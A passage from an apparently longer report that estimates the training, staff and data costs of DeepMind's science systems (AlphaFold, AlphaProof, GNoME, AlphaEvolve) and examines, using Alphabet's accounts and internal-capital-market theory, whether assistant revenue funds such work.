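| AlphaEvolve | Whatever Gemini learned from; the search itself adds programs and scores to the prompts | Gemini is the engine | No for the engine; a finished algorithm may contain nothing about people |

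## What does a restricted science system cost?

The computing for AlphaFold 2's final training run would have cost an outside customer about $34,000 at Google's public prices, an amount many university departments could afford.

But the final training run is only a small part of what a science system costs. The developer first tries many designs that don't work, and pays the people who think of them. Somebody has to collect the training data and check the predictions, in a laboratory or by simulation. Once the system works, every prediction uses more computing. Some of these costs are hundreds of times larger than the cost of the final run, and DeepMind did not have to pay the largest of them.

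### The AlphaFold 2 run

Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 cores of the TPU v3, a chip that Google designs for machine learning. The main stage took about a week, and a second stage, on longer pieces of protein, took about four more days. In 2020 Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU* page listed a v3 device with eight cores at $8.00 an hour. The sum is then:

- 128 cores ÷ 8 = 16 devices
- 16 × $8.00 = $128 an hour
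- 11 days × 24 = 264 hours
- 264 × $128 = $33,792

The price has hardly changed since. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform pricing* for 2026 lists the same eight cores at $9.20, so the run would cost $38,861. Alphabet presumably paid less than either figure, because it owns the chips and a list price includes a profit.

*Do Not Disturb My Circles* (Dubach, 2026) gives a much higher estimate for the run, "under $1 million", based on $32 an hour for each of 128 chips. But the AlphaFold paper's 128 are cores, not chips, and $32 was the hourly price of 32 cores, as Data Center Knowledge's *You Can Now Rent an Entire AI Supercomputer from Google Cloud* also reported. The method therefore overstates the cost by a factor of 32. Dubach's comparison with OpenAI's cost of answering users still holds, since the $2.3 billion he gives for 2024 is about $6 million a day.

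Using more chips makes a training run faster without making it cheaper. *ScaleFold* (2024) completed AlphaFold's initial training in under 10 hours on 2,080 NVIDIA H100s, graphics processors (GPUs) widely used for AI. NVIDIA also reported a 12-hour version on 1,056 of them. The faster run used up to 20,800 chip-hours and the slower one about 12,700, so saving about two hours raised the cost by as much as 64%. A science team inside a company with large data centres may still find this worthwhile, because it can test an idea overnight instead of waiting a week.

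### AlphaFold 3, AlphaProof and GNoME

AlphaFold 3 almost certainly cost more. The main text of Abramson and colleagues' paper describes three training stages, on progressively larger pieces of molecule, but gives neither the number of chips nor the number of days. The nearest guide is an academic copy. OpenFold3 Team's *OpenFold3-preview2 Technical Report* describes 155,000 training steps on 256 H100s, with settings taken from the AlphaFold 3 paper. Google Cloud rents out a machine with eight H100s for $101.01 an hour, so 256 of them cost

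32 × $101.01 × 24 ≈ $77,600 a day.

A month at that rate would cost $2.3 million. The month is only an illustration, since the OpenFold3 report gives the number of training steps, not days. The estimate also uses Google's list price, which is high. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for a similar chip, which would bring the month's cost to about $280,000 to $550,000.

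AlphaFold 3 is a small network, with around 500 million weights, but it needs a lot of computing. In *MegaFold*, La, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that each training step of an open copy took roughly a hundred times as long as one for a language model of about the same size. A language model compares every word with every other word, so the work in that part of the network grows with the square of the text's length. AlphaFold 3 keeps an entry for every pair of positions in a molecule and updates each pair using every third position, so the work grows with the cube of the length. Doubling the input length from 96 to 192 increased the memory needed for this operation from 3.75 to 24.61 gigabytes. La and colleagues also found that the chips spent 38 per cent of the time waiting for other processors to prepare the data. Better software, including their own, has since removed some of this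 waste.

For AlphaProof, the figures in Hubert and colleagues' paper allow a rough estimate of the first stage, in which a network of 3 billion weights read about 15 trillion tokens of code and mathematical text, counting repeats. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token:

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²³ operations.

Denain and Wu estimate the cost of training by dividing the number of operations by the chip's usable speed, which they assume is 15 to 35 per cent of its full speed, and multiplying by the hourly price. On their assumptions, AlphaProof's initial training on text cost between about $300,000 and $1.5 million. The reinforcement learning that followed probably cost more, and each of the hardest problems needed its own extra training.

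GNoME's spending was different, because its main expense was probably checking candidate structures. Each of its 2.2 million structures had to pass a quantum-chemistry calculation, and the candidates that failed needed one too. Google Cloud charges about 5.6 cents an hour for one ordinary virtual processor. At that price, each processor-hour in the average calculation adds about $120,000 for the 2.2 million structures, so an average of ten hours would cost about $1.2 million. Any system that improves by testing its own proposals has this expense, which grows with the number of proposals.

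### What the AlphaFold 2 sum leaves out

The $34,000 covers one training run, but Jumper and colleagues describe at least six. They trained one model to generate extra training data, then five final models from different random starting points. Six full runs would cost $203,000, or somewhat less if some of the models shared a stage of training. The team also retrained the network without certain parts to see which mattered, and must have tried ideas that the paper doesn't report.

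Nobody has published a count of those attempts, but other companies' accounts give some idea of what share of computing goes into final runs. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only 9.6 per cent going into the final runs of models it released. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3 and 22.6 per cent. If DeepMind's six runs were a similar fraction of the whole, developing AlphaFold 2 took between $0.9 million and $2.1 million of computing. The total could be lower, since all three companies mainly build general models and a bad protein model can be spotted early. Academics who rebuilt AlphaFold 2 found that it reaches about 90 per cent of its final accuracy in the first 3 per cent of the training time, so a team can abandon a poor design after spending perhaps $1,000 on it.

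People cost far more than chips. The AlphaFold 2 paper has 34 authors, all but one of them at DeepMind. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, the work began in 2018, and the second version won its competition in 2020. Suppose that half the authors worked on it full time for two years and that each cost $400,000 a year with overheads. Both numbers are guesses, but they give

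17 × 2 × $400,000 = $13.6 million,

which is about 400 times the final run. Assistants have the opposite balance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in 2024 that hardware made up 47 to 67 per cent of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, and research staff 29 to 49 per cent. A company that wants a system like AlphaFold has to find a few dozen unusual people and leave them alone for some years, and these are often the people an assistant team would like to hire.

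The largest expense is missing from DeepMind's books altogether. By 2021 experimenters had worked out the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, according to Jumper and colleagues, and the Protein Data Bank made them available for training. If an average structure took one researcher six months, at $100,000 a year including equipment, then the collection cost

100,000 × $50,000 = $5 billion.

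This guess is deliberately low, but it is still about 150,000 times the price of the run. Governments, charities and universities paid most of it over half a century, for reasons unrelated to AI, and anyone can download the result for free. The protein sequences also came largely from public collections. When the team removed both large databases of sequences gathered from soil, seawater and other environments, mean accuracy fell by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale.

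DeepMind also got its most important test for free, because the organisers of CASP ran it and laboratories contributed unpublished structures. Few other sciences have a test like this. A developer that wanted to do for battery chemistry or plant breeding what AlphaFold did for proteins might have to pay for the experiments itself, and they would cost far more than the computing.

A single prediction costs between a few cents and a few dollars, but predicting every known protein costs millions. A protein of 384 amino acids takes 1.1 minutes on an older NVIDIA chip, the V100, which Google Cloud rents for $2.85 an hour, so the prediction costs about five cents. One with 2,500 amino acids takes 2.1 hours and costs $6. Dubach describes a documentary scene in which Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, works out that predicting every known protein in advance would be less trouble than building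 a server to take requests. *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins* puts the resulting public database at over 214 million structures. At 0.6 minutes each, the time for a protein of 256 amino acids, they would take 2.1 million chip-hours and cost about $6 million. At the ten seconds each that Hassabis assumed, they would cost $1.7 million. On either estimate, predicting the structures in the database used far more computing than the training run.

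AlphaFold 3's predictions can't all be computed in advance, because there are too many possible combinations of molecules. Google runs a free server that allows each user 30 predictions a day. *SpatialPPIv2* reports that AlphaFold 3 took 23 minutes on average to predict one complex on a machine with four H100s, which is about $5 at list price if only one of the chips was busy. Hard cases cost more because they benefit from more attempts. Abramson and colleagues found that predictions of how antibodies bind kept improving up to 1,000 separate attempts, compared with the usual five.

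| AlphaFold 2 | Basis | Rough cost | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One final run | 128 cores for 11 days | $34,000 | DeepMind |
| All research computing | Six runs, taken as 10 to 23 per cent of the total | $0.9–2.1 million | DeepMind |
| Staff | 17 people for two years (a guess) | $14 million | DeepMind |
| Filling the database | 214 million predictions | $2–6 million | DeepMind and its partner |
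| Protein structures | 100,000 at six months each (a guess) | $5 billion or more | The public, mostly |

The costs that fell mainly on DeepMind total about $20 million, or 600 times the figure for the run alone. This total is uncertain because most of it depends on a guess about salaries, but it would have to be ten times too low for AlphaFold 2 to look expensive compared with an assistant.

### Next to the cost of an assistant

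Dubach cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4, $191 million for Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023, and more than $500 million for the OpenAI model released in 2025 as GPT-4.5. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, by which time the most expensive training run had cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. That is about $800 million, or the cost of more than 20,000 AlphaFold 2 runs. These estimates include hardware wear and electricity but not a cloud company's profit, so the gap would be wider if the costs were measured the same way.

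Whole budgets differ even more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reported $8.945 billion for the whole first half of the year. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends the cost of AlphaFold 2's final run every 27 seconds, and the $20 million cost of the whole project in under four and a half hours. Much of Anthropic's spending goes to serving customers, so this compares AlphaFold 2 with Anthropic's whole business, not with the training of any one model.

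In the earlier invented example of cross-subsidy, a science system cost 12 on its own and an assistant cost 100. By comparison, AlphaFold 2's whole cost is less than 3 per cent of one frontier training run, and a far smaller share of what an assistant company spends in a year. A hybrid developer could therefore build a similar system from scratch, sharing nothing with the assistant, and the lost saving would be very small relative to its budget. For science systems of this size, economies of scope are a weak reason to reuse an assistant's weights.

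The difference in training cost between specialised science models and frontier models is also unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI found that the computation used to train the largest specialised protein models had been growing about 2.2-fold a year since 2022, though this estimate has wide uncertainty. The cost of training frontier models grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024.

### Rebuilding AlphaFold 3 outside Google

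If costs are this low, organisations without a rich parent company should also be able to build such systems, and several have. DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, initially without the code. Within about eight months, three other groups had described similar systems. IntuitionLabs' *Comparing AI Biology Foundation Models* attributes Chai-1 to the start-up Chai Discovery and Boltz to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The third, Protenix, came from ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, which also runs a popular assistant and so is a hybrid developer itself.

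OpenFold3 took longer, and is the most open of the four. It has a core team of 16, led from Columbia University, and more than 60 contributors in all, from drug companies, chip makers, a national laboratory and several universities. None of them had to buy 256 H100s for it. The OpenFold3 team thanks Novo Nordisk, the Danish supercomputer Gefion, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the biotechnology company Absci and the University of Bristol for computing resources. The project is run by the OpenFold Consortium, a nonprofit whose members, according to NVIDIA, include Bayer, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson. In effect, the customers pooled their resources, because each would rather share the cost of a structure predictor than depend on Google for one, and a cost in the low millions is easy to share.

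Reproductions of AlphaFold 3 come close to matching it but don't quite do so. In tests that the OpenFold3 team published in 2026, AlphaFold 3 was still the best overall at predicting how small molecules sit in proteins, the task that matters most for drugs. OpenFold3 and Protenix were about level behind it. OpenFold3 matched or slightly beat AlphaFold 3 on single proteins and on proteins bound to RNA, mostly by margins that could be due to chance, and was slightly behind on pairs of proteins and on proteins bound to DNA. The gap was clearest on antibodies. Every system's predictions improved with more attempts, but AlphaFold 3's improved the most. The team was testing its own system alongside its rivals', but it still concluded that no reproduction had fully matched AlphaFold 3 on every type of molecule.

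Part of the remaining gap has little to do with spending on chips. On small molecules, OpenFold3 often produced a good structure but failed to pick it out from its other attempts. The first preview also had simple programming errors. One piece of code multiplied the labels of two protein chains instead of testing whether they matched, and another applied a distance limit wrongly when scoring confidence. The team fixed these errors and trained the model for longer. DeepMind must have made similar mistakes in private, and part of its spending on salaries paid for the work of fixing them.

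### Is it cheaper to be second?

The rebuilders started with much that DeepMind had already paid for. They knew that the approach worked, which is the most expensive thing to find out. They had a paper describing the architecture and training settings, and the OpenFold3 team also had helpful conversations with AlphaFold 3's developers. They also used DeepMind's earlier models. To enlarge its training data, the OpenFold3 team used the published weights of AlphaFold 2 to predict two structures for each of 13 million protein sequences. At 0.6 minutes each on a V100, those 26 million predictions would take 260,000 chip-hours and cost about $740,000, perhaps as much as the training itself. The consortium has since put the results online, so the next team can skip that step.

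Evidence from general models is weaker. Denain and Wu reasoned that a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work, and so should spend a larger share of its computing on final runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6 per cent, against OpenAI's 9.6, fits this, but Z.ai's 12.3 per cent barely does, and MiniMax's falls to about 12 per cent without its video models. Denain and Wu call the result inconclusive. The advantage of being second is easier to see with AlphaFold 3, because the leader published its method and everybody trains on the same public archive. The second developer saves almost entirely on the search for a design, and still needs about as many chips as the first once it has a design to copy.

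A wealthy parent company is therefore most useful at the beginning, when nobody knows whether a problem can be solved and there are no results to show a drug company in return for its money. DeepMind could pay a team for years under those conditions. A consortium of customers probably could not have done so in 2018, though it could take over once the idea had been shown to work. The first developer also can't charge much for its system if a free and nearly equal version appears within a year, so even a project that cost only $20 million may not earn that back. Free versions need funding too. The OpenFold Consortium says that keeping open models at this level takes continuing investment in computing, data and software engineers, and it is looking for partners.

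All these prices are for systems that answer one kind of question, using data that other people had already gathered. Models trained more broadly on protein sequences already use about ten times as much computing as specialised ones, according to Epoch AI. Hubinger's STEM AI would have to reason across all of science and engineering. AlphaProof covers only mathematics, and just processing the human-written material it learned from may have cost more than $1 million. A general scientific reasoner trained without human text would most likely have to learn from enormous amounts of simulation and trial and error. It could easily cost as much as a frontier assistant, which is more than a group of drug companies could pay for with borrowed supercomputer time.

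## Does the money for Google DeepMind's science come from its assistant?

Gemini didn't fund AlphaFold 2 or GNoME. DeepMind published both before Google released Gemini, and Google's advertising business paid for them. Later systems are harder to judge, because Alphabet publishes neither Gemini's total revenue nor its spending on science. AlphaEvolve probably helps fund Gemini rather than the reverse, because it seems to save Google more each year than it costs, and some of the saving goes to Gemini.

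### DeepMind's accounts

DeepMind Technologies Limited, Google DeepMind's British company, must file annual accounts, which are the closest thing to a public record of what the laboratory costs.

| Year | Turnover | Administrative expenses | Profit or loss after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54m | £334m | −£302m |
| 2018 | £103m | Staff alone cost £398m | −£470m |
| 2019 | £266m | £717m | −£477m |
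| 2020 | £826m | £780m | £44m |
| 2021 | £1,365m | £1,254m | £102m |
| 2022 | £1,081m | £1,010m | £61m |
| 2023 | £1,527m | £1,391m | £113m |
| 2024 | £1,325m | £1,114m | £174m |

A DeepMind spokeswoman told Business Insider that the 2017 turnover came mostly from work for Google, such as using AI to cool its data centres. Google lent DeepMind money to cover its remaining costs. Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* (2019) reported that the debt due for repayment had reached £1.04 billion by the end of 2018. Google waived the debt in 2019, writing off £1.1 billion in loans and interest, according to BusinessLive's *Google's DeepMind swallows £1.1bn in funding as losses mount* (2020). The waiver covered most of DeepMind's losses from 2017 to 2019, which totalled £1.25 billion.

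A year later DeepMind was profitable because its turnover had tripled, although its expenses had also risen. The turnover consists of payments from other Alphabet companies for research and development. TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021) called the filing vague and suggested that any profitability was inseparable from Google's own products.

### Why a payment from Google is not a sale

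A payment between two companies with the same owner doesn't show that the buyer thought the work was worth the price, as a purchase by a stranger who was free to refuse would, because the owner decides what the buyer will pay. The companies still have to set a price because tax authorities expect related companies to charge each other roughly what strangers would. Otherwise a group could move its profits to wherever taxes were lowest. Related companies usually charge cost plus a margin for contract research, and according to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, its fees include such a margin.

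DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) records that in 2022 the company's expenses fell by £244 million and its turnover fell by £284 million. A firm with outside customers would normally keep its revenue when it cut its costs. From 2020 to 2023 DeepMind's turnover stayed between 6 and 10 per cent above its expenses, and in 2024 it was 19 per cent above. The profit of £174 million therefore reflects a pricing formula and is not evidence of demand for DeepMind's science. The payments cancel out in Alphabet's group accounts because DeepMind's revenue is another subsidiary's expense.

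The accounts also cover only part of the laboratory. DeepMind Technologies has no branches outside the United Kingdom, but Google DeepMind also has many researchers in the United States. DeepMind Technologies has no staff of its own, so other Alphabet companies employ the researchers and charge it for them. Staff and related costs came to £1,012 million in 2024.

DeepMind owns almost no equipment. Its tangible assets were worth £176,000 at the end of 2024, and it used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating that year. This averages 845 kilowatts, enough for about 80 servers with eight H100s each if the offices used nothing. Gemini's training must therefore take place in data centres that belong to other parts of Alphabet. DeepMind also doesn't break down its turnover, so an outsider can't tell how much of the money was for work on proteins and how much was for Gemini.

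### Advertising paid for AlphaFold 2 and GNoME

The dates are better evidence than the accounts of where the money came from. DeepMind developed AlphaFold 2 between 2018 and 2020, when Google had no product like Gemini and its cloud business was losing money, which left advertising as the source of the money. AlphaFold 2 cost roughly $20 million, about 1 per cent of the £1.5 billion that DeepMind spent in 2019 and 2020, so Google was supporting a whole laboratory in which protein folding was a small expense.

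Revenue from an assistant contributed little to any of the restricted systems in DeepMind's best-known work. GNoME came out in November 2023, a week before Google released the first version of Gemini. Google began charging consumers for its best Gemini model in February 2024. DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 that May, so they must have done most of the work on it before Google began charging.

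Google may have funded DeepMind's science as part of general AI research that it hoped would lead to something like Gemini, and DeepMind's researchers did later help build Gemini. But until such a product brings in revenue, another business or the shareholders have to pay for the research. The history of AlphaFold therefore shows that a very profitable company can fund restricted science, but it is little evidence of whether revenue from an assistant could do so.

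Search advertising was also an unusually safe source of money. When a business charges customers more than the stand-alone cost of what they buy, a rival can undercut it. In 2024 a United States federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, so its advertisers had few alternatives. Gemini's customers, by contrast, can switch to ChatGPT or Claude in an afternoon.

### Where Gemini appears in Alphabet's accounts

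Gemini could in principle have helped fund Google DeepMind's science since 2024. Alphabet's financial reports don't show whether it has, because they spread Gemini's revenue across several lines and record much of its cost elsewhere.

Alphabet divides its business into three segments. Google Services contains Search, YouTube, Android and consumer subscriptions. Google Cloud sells computing and software to other organisations. Other Bets contains smaller companies, such as the self-driving taxi firm Waymo. According to its *FAQs and General Information*, Alphabet counts consumer payments for Google AI Pro and Ultra as subscription revenue in Google Services, along with subscriptions to YouTube TV and American football. It counts companies' payments for Gemini Enterprise under Google Cloud. Gemini also helps to answer search queries, and any extra advertising revenue from this goes under Search.

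Most of the cost of developing Gemini is not included in any of these segments. Alphabet charges each segment for the data centres and offices it uses, but according to Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*, it does not charge them for certain shared AI research, including the staff and computing used to develop its general models. Those costs go into a separate category called "Alphabet-level activities", which also includes philanthropy, some fines and some central office costs.

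| Operating profit or loss | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Services | $95.9bn | $121.3bn | $139.4bn |
| Google Cloud | $1.7bn | $6.1bn | $13.9bn |
| Other Bets | −$4.1bn | −$4.4bn | −$7.5bn |
| Alphabet-level activities | −$9.2bn | −$10.5bn | −$16.8bn |
| Total | $84.3bn | $112.4bn | $129.0bn |

The figures in Alphabet's annual accounts make the two segments that sell Gemini look more profitable than they would if they paid to develop it. The $16.8 billion lost at the Alphabet level in 2025 is roughly an upper limit on what the company spent that year on the shared AI research it keeps out of the segments. That loss may also include some spending on DeepMind's science, but Alphabet doesn't list it.

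When executives discuss Gemini, they mostly cite user numbers. The Gemini app had 950 million monthly users in July 2026, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), and 1 billion by October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Many of these users pay nothing. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Transcript* reports that the unit cost of serving Gemini fell by 78 per cent over 2025, but doesn't give the cost itself.

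Even with all of Alphabet's internal records, Gemini's contribution would be hard to calculate. Google says that its AI features lead people to search more, which would mean that Gemini brings in some advertising revenue. Some investors fear the opposite, that people who get their answers from AI will see fewer advertisements. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that search revenue grew by 12 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, down from 17 per cent in the second. If Gemini takes business away from Search, its subscription revenue overstates what it adds to Alphabet's income. The published totals don't rule out either possibility.

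### Does any developer have a surplus to share?

Alphabet is very profitable, but it is spending more cash than its businesses bring in. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $127.6 billion and an operating profit of $40.6 billion. It spent $51.4 billion on data centres, servers and other property, more than twice as much as a year earlier, while its businesses brought in $42.3 billion of cash. Its free cash flow, the cash left after such purchases, was therefore minus $9.1 billion, compared with minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter.

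Profit and cash can diverge like this because Alphabet pays for a server at once but spreads the cost over about six years when it calculates profit. Much of its present spending will therefore reduce profits later.

Alphabet has been raising the difference from investors. It issued $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter, according to Rijo (2026) in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Gerut put the share sale that Alphabet announced in June at $84.8 billion. Alphabet plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion on property and equipment in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027. About 60 per cent of the 2026 spending is for servers, according to S&P Global (2026).

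None of this would stop Alphabet from building another AlphaFold 2, since $20 million is tiny next to these sums. The general science reasoner that Hubinger had in mind could cost far more. If its final training run cost as much as the most expensive run to date, about $800 million, and final runs were again 10 to 23 per cent of all research computing, the computing would cost $3.5 billion to $8 billion in total. Alphabet could afford that, because its operating profit is about $160 billion a year. But because its free cash flow is negative, it would have to borrow the money, sell more shares or take the chips from other work.

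OpenAI has no surplus. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reported revenue of $10 billion for the third quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Its revenue had almost tripled in a year, and part of the spending is on future models, so ChatGPT may well earn more than it costs to run from day to day. But a company that stopped training new models would soon lose its customers to rivals. For now, OpenAI's investors are paying for part of the assistant and for any science that doesn't cover its own costs.

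Anthropic has no advertising business to support Claude. At the third-quarter rate of spending that Epoch AI reported, the company needs close to $40 billion of revenue a year to cover computing and infrastructure, before paying staff. An assistant company can grow very fast and still have little money to spare, because each new model costs more than the last.

So the developer best able to fund restricted science is the one that depends least on revenue from its assistant. This is a problem for the proposal, which was meant to work for any company with a successful assistant. Funding science with assistant revenue may become easier if competition weakens or training costs stop rising, but customers would then probably pay more for their assistants than they do now.

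### AlphaEvolve's savings

AlphaEvolve helps to pay for Gemini. Novikov and colleagues describe two savings that Google had already made by May 2025.

The first came from the rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors are half idle, or the other way round, which leaves the spare capacity unusable. AlphaEvolve's rule fits jobs together better and recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity. The second came from code that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the matrices into blocks, which made this code 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

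Google hasn't put a price on either, but a rough estimate of the first is possible. Rijo gives Alphabet's depreciation, the yearly cost of its equipment as it wears out, as $8.37 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Suppose that 80 per cent of it is for data centres and what is in them. Suppose also that Google's data centres use 50 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, up from about 31 in 2024, and pay $70 per megawatt-hour. Then:

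- depreciation: $8.37 billion × 4 × 80% = $26.8 billion a year
- electricity: 50 million megawatt-hours × $70 = $3.5 billion a year
- total: $30.3 billion a year
- 0.7% of the total: $212 million a year

This estimate is probably too high. Google measured the 0.7 per cent on the machines it had in 2025 or earlier, and has since bought an enormous number of AI chips, which may not have the same problem. If only half the present fleet benefits, the saving is about $106 million. Machines that do more work also use more electricity, so Google doesn't avoid all of the electricity cost. Google also had a reinforcement learning method for the same job, which would have captured some of the gain without AlphaEvolve. On the other hand, Google is short of computing capacity, and customers would pay more for the recovered machines than Google pays to own them.

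The training saving is smaller. One per cent of an $800 million run is $8 million. If the faster code also ran in all the experiments that led up to the run, the saving would be about $35 million to $80 million for each new generation of Gemini.

AlphaEvolve itself is cheap to develop. The paper has 18 authors, who would cost $7.2 million a year at the $400,000 each assumed for AlphaFold 2. Even if the computing cost several times as much as the staff, AlphaEvolve would probably save Google more than it spends. Its incremental cost is then negative, because Alphabet's total costs are lower with AlphaEvolve than without it:

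C(with AlphaEvolve) − C(without AlphaEvolve) < 0.

It would pass Faulhaber's test even if it had never had a customer. It has had customers since July 2026 because Google now sells it as a cloud service. Alphabet includes those sales in Google Cloud's revenue, which was $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and doesn't report them separately.

Baseman's warning about thin layers on expensive shared inputs applies here, since these sums leave out the cost of creating Gemini. Including that cost probably wouldn't change the result. CodeEvolve got comparable results on several problems with language models that anyone can download, so a company could have built something similar without paying for a frontier model.

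### Isomorphic Labs and its customers

DeepMind's protein work has also attracted money from outside Alphabet. Demis Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs with methods that grew out of AlphaFold. In January 2024 the company announced agreements with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis. Lilly agreed to pay $45 million upfront and Novartis $37.5 million, and the two could pay about $2.9 billion more if the work reaches agreed milestones. The upfront payments total about four times the estimated cost of AlphaFold 2.

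The Lilly and Novartis deals are real sales, since both companies could have gone elsewhere. They are some evidence that a system with no model of people can find paying customers. But most of the money depends on the drugs succeeding, and many candidates fail. The companies are also paying for chemists and years of design work, in which structure prediction is only one tool.

Isomorphic still needed investors. In 2025 it raised $600 million in its first outside round, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, though Alphabet and its venture fund GV also took part. A company raises that much because it expects to spend far more than its customers will pay for some time. If the drugs fail, the investors will bear most of the loss, and users of Gemini will hardly be affected. This is a different way to fund restricted science, in which the developer puts it in a separate company and finds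 shareholders who want to own that company in particular. It works for drugs because a single success can be worth billions, but it would be harder to arrange for GNoME's crystals.

### Which systems receive a subsidy?

Under Faulhaber's test, a system receives a subsidy if it brings in less money than it adds to the company's costs. The costs below are the rough estimates made earlier, but for most of the systems the result holds even if those estimates are several times too high or too low.

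| System | What it brings in | What it adds to costs | Subsidised? | Who covers the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Almost nothing directly; DeepMind gave away the code and the predictions | About $20 million | Yes | Google's advertising |
| GNoME | Nothing directly; DeepMind published the crystals | Probably millions | Yes | Google's advertising |
| AlphaFold 3 | Some part of Isomorphic's payments from drug companies | Probably tens of millions | Unclear | Alphabet and Isomorphic's investors |
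| AlphaProof | No known sales | At least several million | Probably | Alphabet as a whole |
| AlphaEvolve | Savings of perhaps $100–200 million a year, and cloud sales | Perhaps tens of millions a year | No | There is no gap |
| Gemini | Not published | Not published | Unknown | Unknown |

AlphaEvolve is the one system that clearly pays for itself. It contains a model of people, but that is probably not why it pays for itself. Its savings are large because Google spends so much on computing that even a small improvement is worth a lot. A restricted system can do the same kind of work. The cooling system that brought DeepMind some of its first income from Google learned from temperatures, pump speeds and other data centre readings, which could not have taught it psychology. A developer with large industrial operations of its own may therefore be able to support some restricted systems through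 the savings they make, without money from an assistant.

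## Does a developer keep paying when its assistant business is under pressure?

A developer's ability to pay for science AI is a poor guide to whether it will keep paying. Alphabet could easily have afforded to keep the AlphaFold team together, but Google DeepMind had broken it up by the summer of 2026. Most of the people who wrote the AlphaFold papers had moved to other work, some of it on Gemini, and nearly a quarter had left the company. Breaking up the team saved little money, since the whole of AlphaFold 2 had cost about $20 million. Google was short of researchers and chips, and its assistant had fallen behind competitors. OpenAI and Meta have also broken up science groups that cost them very little.

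### How a company divides its money

Economists call the way a company shares out money among its own businesses an *internal capital market*. A division that wants to invest has to persuade headquarters, whereas an independent firm has to persuade a bank or outside investors. Headquarters can spend one division's profit on another.

Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, describes how headquarters can use this power well. Suppose a company has a software division and a paint division, each could borrow 1 against its own assets, and software has much better prospects. If the divisions were separate firms, a bank that preferred software couldn't stop the paint maker from borrowing elsewhere. Headquarters owns both sets of assets, so it can borrow 2 against them and spend it all on software. Stein calls this *winner-picking*. It can make the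 company more valuable even if the company raises no more money than two separate firms would.

Headquarters can practice winner-picking, which means moving money to the projects it ranks highest. This lets it pay for protein research that no bank would fund, as Google did in 2018. It can also withdraw all of that money once another division looks more promising, and the science team can't then borrow against its own work. Stein's model implies that headquarters sometimes does better with a small set of similar projects, because they are easier to rank. A coding assistant and a protein structure predictor are hard to compare, and only the assistant has monthly sales figures.

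Internal politics can push money the other way. In Scharfstein and Stein's *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000), each division manager divides a fixed amount of time between productive work and "resumé-polishing", which means becoming more attractive to other employers. Managers also enjoy running a productive division. To keep a manager, the chief executive has to make sure that

w + γθk(I) ≥ g(r).

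On the left, w is the manager's cash pay, I is the money invested in the division, and θk(I) is the division's output from that money. A strong division has a high θ. The small number γ converts the output into the manager's enjoyment of it. On the right, g(r) is the value of the best outside offer after the manager has spent time r looking for one.

The manager of a strong division may already enjoy running it enough to turn down an outside offer. The manager of a weak division often doesn't, and also gives up less by neglecting productive work, so managers of weak divisions spend more time on their résumés. To keep them, the chief executive has to raise either their pay or investment in their divisions. Shareholders would prefer her to pay cash, because extra investment in a weak division is mostly wasted. But she is an employee too, and she would rather give the division a bigger budget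 than give up cash she could have used for something else. As a result, strong divisions end up supporting weak ones, which Scharfstein and Stein call a kind of "socialism".

Scharfstein (1998), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II*, found that among 165 conglomerates in 1979, divisions in manufacturing industries with good prospects tended to invest less than independent firms did, and those in industries with poor prospects tended to invest more. The effect was strongest in smaller divisions and in companies whose managers owned little of the stock.

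Scharfstein and Stein's account implies that politics should protect a science group, since it is usually small and earns little. However, they assume that a manager is valuable to the company for running one particular division. A protein researcher who is very good at machine learning is also useful to an assistant. The company can try to keep that researcher by offering a bigger science budget or a senior job on the assistant, and it gains more from the second offer when the assistant is in trouble.

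### What oil companies cut in 1986

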